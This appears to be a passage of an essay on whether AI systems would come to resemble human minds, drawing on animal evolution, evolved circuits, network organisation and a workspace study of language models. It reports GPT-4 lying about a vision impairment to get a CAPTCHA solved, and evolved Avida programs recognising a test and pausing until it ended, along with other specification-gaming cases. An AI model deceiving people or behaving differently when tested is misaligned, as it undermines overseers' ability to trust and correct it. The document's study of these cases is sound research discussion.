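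An agent that survives only as a means to an end would behave like us in some ways, but its motives would work differently. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that to really care about its survival, a system would need something like a body, with parts that depend on one another and can fail. He imagined a robot whose skills fade without practice but which overheats when it practises. Such a robot might ask to postpone a task until tomorrow.

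If the argument from selection is sound, it supports behavioural resemblance in a few respects, and perhaps architectural resemblance if blind evolution produces lasting drives. These drives would not be especially human. Hendrycks's examples of selfishness include lions that kill the cubs of rivals and a parasite that makes ants climb blades of grass. He also notes that selfishness in his sense does not always involve self-preservation, since a bee that dies defending its hive helps spread the genes it shares with its relatives. Human affection and loyalty probably owe a good deal to long childhoods and life in small groups, which a program that copies itself in a second does not have.

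### Human writing as a starting point

A seed AI or an evolving population that starts with a language model may inherit something from the people whose writing the model learned to predict. Predicting that writing well requires information about its subjects, including what people know, what they want and how they make excuses. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model hired a person online to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers had set up the deception by giving the model a false name and an account, but the model came up with the excuse itself. Quanta Magazine points out that the internet is full of descriptions of the trouble such puzzles cause people with poor sight.

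Boudry likewise attributes deception by language models to their having learned from the writing of people who deceive. He thinks a model that tells a lie only appears to deceive, just as one that declares its undying love only appears to have romantic feelings. A critic can generalise this into an objection to the whole argument from inheritance, because a system might copy what people say without having any of the mental organisation that led them to say it.

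This objection is stronger for feelings than for reasoning. A model can write a convincing description of fear without being afraid. But if it reliably solves new algebra problems, it must have some working method, and it learned from text in which people use their own concepts and steps. Its method may still be one that no person would use.

The inheritance also has to survive further selection. Developers who train a language model on tasks often subtract a penalty from its score for moving away from the original model. If training finds the best compromise between score and penalty, the odds between any two responses, a and b, become

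p(a)/p(b) = [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] × e^((s(a) − s(b))/β)

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gives a response, p is the probability after training, s is the response's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a is a human way of solving a problem, b is an unfamiliar way, and the original model is 99 times as likely to produce a as b. If both score the same, the odds stay at 99 to 1. If b scores 0.1 more and β is 0.1, the odds still favor a, by 36 to 1. If β is only 0.01, they favor b by more than 200 to 1. Human habits therefore tend to survive unless they lower the score, in which case their survival depends on the strength of the penalty. Artificial evolution normally has no such penalty, so random changes could gradually remove even harmless habits.

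R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed signs of both outcomes. DeepSeek trained it to reason by rewarding correct answers, without rewarding readable reasoning. The model began to mix languages and became hard to follow. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, as people usually do, performance fell slightly. But R1-Zero also learned to stop partway through a problem, write "wait" and check its work, much as a person might.

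Some of the inheritance can last even if developers replace the model. Hendrycks observes that new systems trained from scratch still resemble old ones because developers reuse datasets, designs and training environments. A successor trained on the same human writing would inherit from people again. One reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* compared AI that escapes human control to feral dogs, which descend from pets and so still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. The comparison is reasonable for small changes. But Boudry and Friederich expect that AI may develop through large leaps and designs made from scratch, and dogs cannot change in these ways. A seed AI could also come to learn mostly from its own experiments and from text written by other AIs, so less of what it learned would come from people.

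Today's self-editing agents keep the whole inheritance because they leave their language models unchanged. If that inheritance lasts, it most strongly supports the view that AI systems will behave like us, and only partly supports the view that their minds will be organised like ours. A system could share our concepts but be organised differently. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who describes AI systems that call on dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting, unified entity in charge.

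We should not expect inheritance from text to produce a fine-grained match. A language model learns from millions of writers, so it is a blend of people, somewhat like Bradley and Saad's imaginary emulation Emma. Writing also leaves out most of what goes on in a writer's head. A reader could not learn from a novelist's collected works how long she can remember a telephone number or how she reacts to a sudden noise, and a fine-grained match would have to get both right.

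## Whether separate searches arrive at the same mechanisms

Testing whether similar problems produce similar minds would require running many searches from unrelated starting points until each produced something intelligent, then examining how each result works. Natural evolution has run roughly this kind of search in a few groups of animals. Researchers have run similar experiments with circuits, simulated agents and small neural networks, which are far from being minds but much easier to analyze.

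### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved the ability to learn from experience and solve puzzles. Some carry halved coconut shells across the sea floor to shelter in later, a behavior that biologists have described as tool use.

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms, which can carry out much of a movement without detailed instructions from the brain. The octopus's learning depends heavily on the brain's vertical lobe, where signals fan out to about 25 million tiny neurons and then converge on far fewer large ones. The hippocampus, which mammals need to form memories, has a somewhat similar arrangement. Binyamin Hochner's group in Jerusalem found that connections in the vertical lobe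 grow stronger with use, as they do in the hippocampus, but through partly different chemistry.

Octopuses and mammals therefore share a principle of learning and perhaps a general wiring plan for memory, while the overall layout and molecular details of their memory systems differ. This supports the view that separate searches arrive at somewhat similar architectures, and counts against their matching in fine detail. However, both lineages inherited neurons and many of the chemicals that neurons use to signal, and a machine would inherit neither.

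### Crows and the circuit that may have evolved twice

Crows are closer relatives, since their line split from ours about 320 million years ago. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* lists abilities in which some birds rival mammals, including making tools, handling abstract numbers, reasoning about causes and anticipating the future. Balakhonov and Rose (2017) gave crows a memory test designed for monkeys and found that they had a similar capacity to monkeys, about four items at a time. A small working memory is one of the main features of the human mind, so the similarity extends beyond behaviour to cognitive architecture.

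Mammals do much of their most complex processing in the neocortex, a sheet of neurons with six layers. Birds lack this sheet, and the corresponding part of their brain, the pallium, consists largely of clusters of neurons. The neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno called these clusters "unspecified balls of neurons" in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). A century ago, this difference led anatomists to suppose that birds act mostly by reflex.

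In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced neural connections and found that birds and mammals process sensory information through similar circuits. According to *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits*, he concluded that both groups had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. If he was right, we can learn little about machines from the similarity, because evolution found the circuit only once.

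Three papers in *Science* in 2025 reopened the question. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed developing neurons in birds, mammals and reptiles. They found that the neurons of the matching circuits form at different times and in different parts of the embryo, and concluded that the circuits had converged.

Another of the papers compared cell types. According to AlphaGalileo's press release *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals*, birds share inhibitory neurons, which damp down activity, with other vertebrates, but their excitatory neurons, which carry information through the pallium, mostly evolved in their own way. The Achucarro Basque Center for Neuroscience, where García-Moreno works, says that a few bird neurons, such as those of the hippocampus, resemble mammalian ones genetically. The third paper, listed in the blog post *Mammals and birds took different paths*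 (2025), reports further similarities in the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active.

The evidence now favours the view that the circuit evolved twice, partly from shared components. The two versions also differ. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that one type of bird neuron sends more feedback to the others than its mammalian counterpart. The bird's input neurons also connect directly to the striatum, a region involved in choosing movements. But both kinds of brain arrange incoming sensations as a map of the body, and both contain something like columns. The article takes the differences as support for multiple realizability, the view that different physical mechanisms can produce the same mental function.

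The selection effect that weakens the evidence from human evolution does not apply to octopuses and crows, but they are only two cases. Both also faced problems common to all animals, such as finding food, and a program evolving on a server may not face those problems.

### A circuit no engineer would have designed

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex published an experiment in 1996 in which artificial evolution designed a circuit directly on a chip. Users could rewire the chip by loading a string of bits. Thompson began with 50 random strings, each specifying the wiring of 100 cells. He fed each circuit a series of tones at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, and the fitness function measured how much the circuit's average output voltage differed between the two.

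An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock to time each cycle, but Thompson did not. Each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the low tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to measure time with parts far too fast for the job. After a few thousand generations, the best circuit could tell the tones apart almost perfectly.

Thompson then held the cells' outputs fixed to see which ones affected performance, and fewer than half did. Some of those had no wired path to the circuit's output, so they presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic interference. The circuit also did worse on a different part of the same chip and outside a temperature range of about ten degrees Celsius. Engineers design around such physical effects, but the fitness function did not penalise circuits for relying on them.

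The evolved circuit behaved like an engineer's circuit but had almost nothing else in common with it. This fits poorly with Minsky's view that searches keep finding the same simple ideas. His Turing machines had only a few symbols and rules to combine, whereas a circuit on a physical chip can exploit countless small physical effects. A program in a simulation has fewer effects to exploit, although it can still exploit mistakes in the simulation.

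*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and dozens of colleagues, collects many such cases. In one, researchers tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but got a radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. In another, simulated creatures that scored points for moving fast grew very tall and fell over. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to remove mutants that copied themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves until it was over.

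The collection also includes convergences with biology, such as the parasites that appeared in Tierra. But people remember and submit stories because they are surprising. The stories are therefore evidence that evolution can find strange mechanisms, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does. Conway Morris's convergences have the same limitation for familiar mechanisms.

### When caution evolves

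People often prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average payoff. *Risk sensitivity as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze et al., 2015) examines whether natural selection could produce this preference. Simulated agents inherited strategies for choosing between gambles that had the same average payoff but different risks, and their payoffs determined how many offspring they had.

Risk aversion evolved only when the gamble was rare and had a large effect on an agent's success. The population also had to be smaller than about 1,000, or divided into groups of 150 or fewer.

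A simple case shows why population size matters. Suppose N agents compete for places in the next generation in proportion to their payoffs. All but one take a sure payoff of 1, and the other gambles on an even chance of 2 or nothing. If the gambler wins, the total payoff is N + 1 and its share is 2/(N + 1). If it loses, its share is zero. Its average share is 1/(N + 1), compared with 1/N if it had taken the sure payoff. Gambling lowers its expected share by a third in a population of two, 0.7% in a population of 150, and 0.1% in a population of 1,000. If agents gamble many times before they reproduce, good and bad luck also tend to cancel out, which makes the reduction smaller still.

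The experiment supports the idea that similar pressures produce similar behaviour. It doesn't support the idea that they produce similar architectures, since the agents needed only an inherited preference, with nothing like anxiety producing it. It also shows how easily a human trait could fail to appear, because a developer who breeds a million programs and scores each on thousands of tasks would meet neither of Hintze's conditions.

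### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A user saw fifteen images and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced variations for the next round. A small neural network drew each picture by taking the position of each point and returning its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output at every point. Researchers can also draw each internal unit's response across the picture to see how the network builds up the image.

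In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of search. They took a network that Picbreeder's users had bred to draw a skull and rewrote it in layers without changing what it computed. They then took a network with the same layered design, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent until its skull looked identical to the first.

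In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull become symmetrical only in the final layer. The earlier layers contain irregular patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

The researchers also changed one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation a "unified factored representation" because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled".

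They trace the difference to history. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, and they had something like a face before it became a skull, so each new feature built on regularities already in place. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished image, and nothing in that process required symmetry to be established first.

However, the comparison does not show that evolution generally produces orderly networks. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm was given Picbreeder images as fixed targets to reproduce. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests they were less orderly. Having no fixed goal may have mattered more than using evolution.

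People's taste probably mattered too. Picbreeder's users like symmetry and recognise faces, and they chose every parent. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports that when an AI model that handles both images and text chose the parents instead, the network behind one evolved skull was much less fractured than the gradient-trained one. But no single weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes. Human taste still influenced this search, because such models learn from pictures and captions that people made.

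A network's wiring also affects how organised it becomes. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept a Picbreeder network's pattern of connections, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent. The trained network was partly organised, with many symmetrical features. They got a similar result by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others, which in one case reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard ways of removing weights did not produce this organisation. The number of layers also had to suit the picture.

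Gradient descent can also produce orderly internals, without an open-ended search, if its objective is changed. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to do a task and a second to compress the first one's internal activity. They rewarded the first network for being easy to compress as well as for doing its task. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns. On a modular arithmetic problem, the method also let a network find the general rule in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps.

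These experiments use tiny networks and a few pictures, and Lehman and Stanley took part in several of them. But one clear example is enough to show that identical behaviour can come from very different mechanisms, and the original comparison provides one. The trained network had learned to copy another network's output perfectly. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a language model learning to reproduce what human brains have written, though they admit the analogy is imperfect. If it holds, a system that started from human writing could match our behaviour and still be organised quite differently.

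A network's internal organisation also affects how much it forgets when it is retrained. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on part of a pattern and then trained them back. Suppose a network computes y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V, and training on only the right side makes that side steeper. If one weight sets the slope of both sides, the left side changes with the right and returns with it. If the connections for the two sides are tangled, each round of training is likely to damage the left side. Networks with an orderly organisation, including those from Picbreeder, forgot much less, provided that the changes were small and fitted that organisation.

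A seed AI has to change parts of itself without breaking the rest. If the first program has a fractured organisation, its improvements may keep damaging abilities it already has.

### Whether trained networks converge

Large networks trained on rich data may still come to resemble one another, even though gradient descent did not rediscover the organisation of Picbreeder's skull. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they handle different kinds of data, such as images and text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

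A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces in a model. Researchers cannot compare two models' representations unit by unit, because the units do not correspond, but they can check whether both models represent the same things as similar. For example, if four of the ten pictures closest to a photograph of a wolf in one model are paired with captions among the ten closest to the wolf's caption in another, the overlap for that item is 40%. Huh and colleagues found that this kind of overlap increased as models became more capable.

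Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the similarity measurements could be misleading. Larger models can get higher scores by chance, and reporting only the best match among many layers makes a high score more likely. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data to estimate the scores expected by chance, then corrected for them. After the correction, measures that compare all the similarities at once largely lost their upward trend. Models still tended to have the same close neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

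Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend because of how it treats the best match among layers. They conclude that convergence of the whole representation remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards.

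*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the trained models scored 0.612, while models with random weights scored 0.864. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the shared design of the networks. The study used one of the measures that chance can inflate, so the exact figures deserve caution. It also found that the trained models were most alike in how they took in a problem, but that this similarity did not extend to how they reasoned about it.

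The safest finding is that different models tend to group the same things together, as people do with wolves and dogs. This is a modest similarity in how they categorize things, and it does not show that they use the same mechanisms. The models may also agree partly because they all learned from photographs and text made by people.

### A workspace inside a language model

The most direct evidence of a human-like mechanism in a machine concerns the global workspace. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that specialised processes such as vision and movement run separately and mostly without our awareness. In this theory, when an item enters the workspace, a shared store of limited capacity, the brain broadcasts it to all these processes, which lets us talk about it, remember it or use it in planning. For example, someone who hears a doorbell while cooking can name the sound, guess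 who is there and turn down the heat.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. A language model passes its input through a series of many layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in activity would affect the chance of each word appearing then or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This identified the patterns of activity that the model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does. They call the set of these patterns the J-space.

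They then tested whether these patterns did more than prepare words. In one experiment, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it went on writing in Spanish. When they suppressed the strongest patterns, the model could still classify text and write fluently, but its accuracy on questions that need several unspoken reasoning steps fell almost to zero.

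Gurnee and colleagues also report three structural signatures of a workspace.

- It occupies the middle of the network. The patterns carry meaningful content from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the output.
- Its capacity is limited. About 25 patterns are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of them are present at any point.
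- It broadcasts. Later parts of the network amplify these patterns up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small set of components passes them along the text. Switching off those components reduced the rate at which the model reported a concept planted in its activity from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random components caused no such drop.

Another experiment gave the model a mixture of the inputs for two countries, such as France and China. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture. From the start of the workspace onwards, the activity jumped to one country or the other. In people, a stimulus that becomes conscious sets off a similarly sudden change in brain activity, which workspace theorists call ignition.

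The researchers do not claim to have found the whole architecture. They did not show that the rest of the network consists of separate specialised modules. The broadcast also runs in one direction through the layers, whereas in the brain it depends on loops that keep activity going.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compared the finding with the neuronal version of the theory, which they helped to develop. They note that the brain's workspace probably relies on special neurons with long fibres, while the model's uses the same units as its automatic processing. Human working memory holds three or four items, and the model's 25 patterns may amount to only a few ideas, since several can describe one thing. The model can access all the earlier text equally easily, and it has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Even so, Dehaene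 and Naccache suggest that brains and machines may both arrive at a workspace because it is a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking.

That would be a striking case of convergence, because nobody built a workspace into the model. But the model learned from text by people who have workspaces, and it may have picked one up from the order in which they set out their thoughts. The experiments do not separate this explanation from the idea that any flexible reasoner needs a workspace. The researchers were also looking for a workspace, and their method started from words the model could say. The method therefore built in the link with verbal report, but not the capacity limit, the broadcasting or the role in reasoning.

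The finding is evidence that the architectures resemble each other in one important part, but it is far from showing a fine-grained match. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Language models come from ordinary training rather than from seed AI or artificial evolution, so these findings are only indirect evidence about the two routes. They are most relevant if a seed AI or an evolving population starts with a language model.

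The papers on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, hyperagents and group-evolving agents report test scores and changes to code, but do not compare the agents' internal organisation with human cognition. Rewriting the agents' code leaves their language models unchanged, so it would not have produced any workspace in those models.

Such an agent does change its scaffold. Hyperagents, for example, added lasting memory and performance tracking to themselves, which resemble human long-term memory and self-monitoring. Any system trying to improve may need such parts. The language model could also have picked them up from its training text, since human writing is full of advice to take notes and check one's progress.
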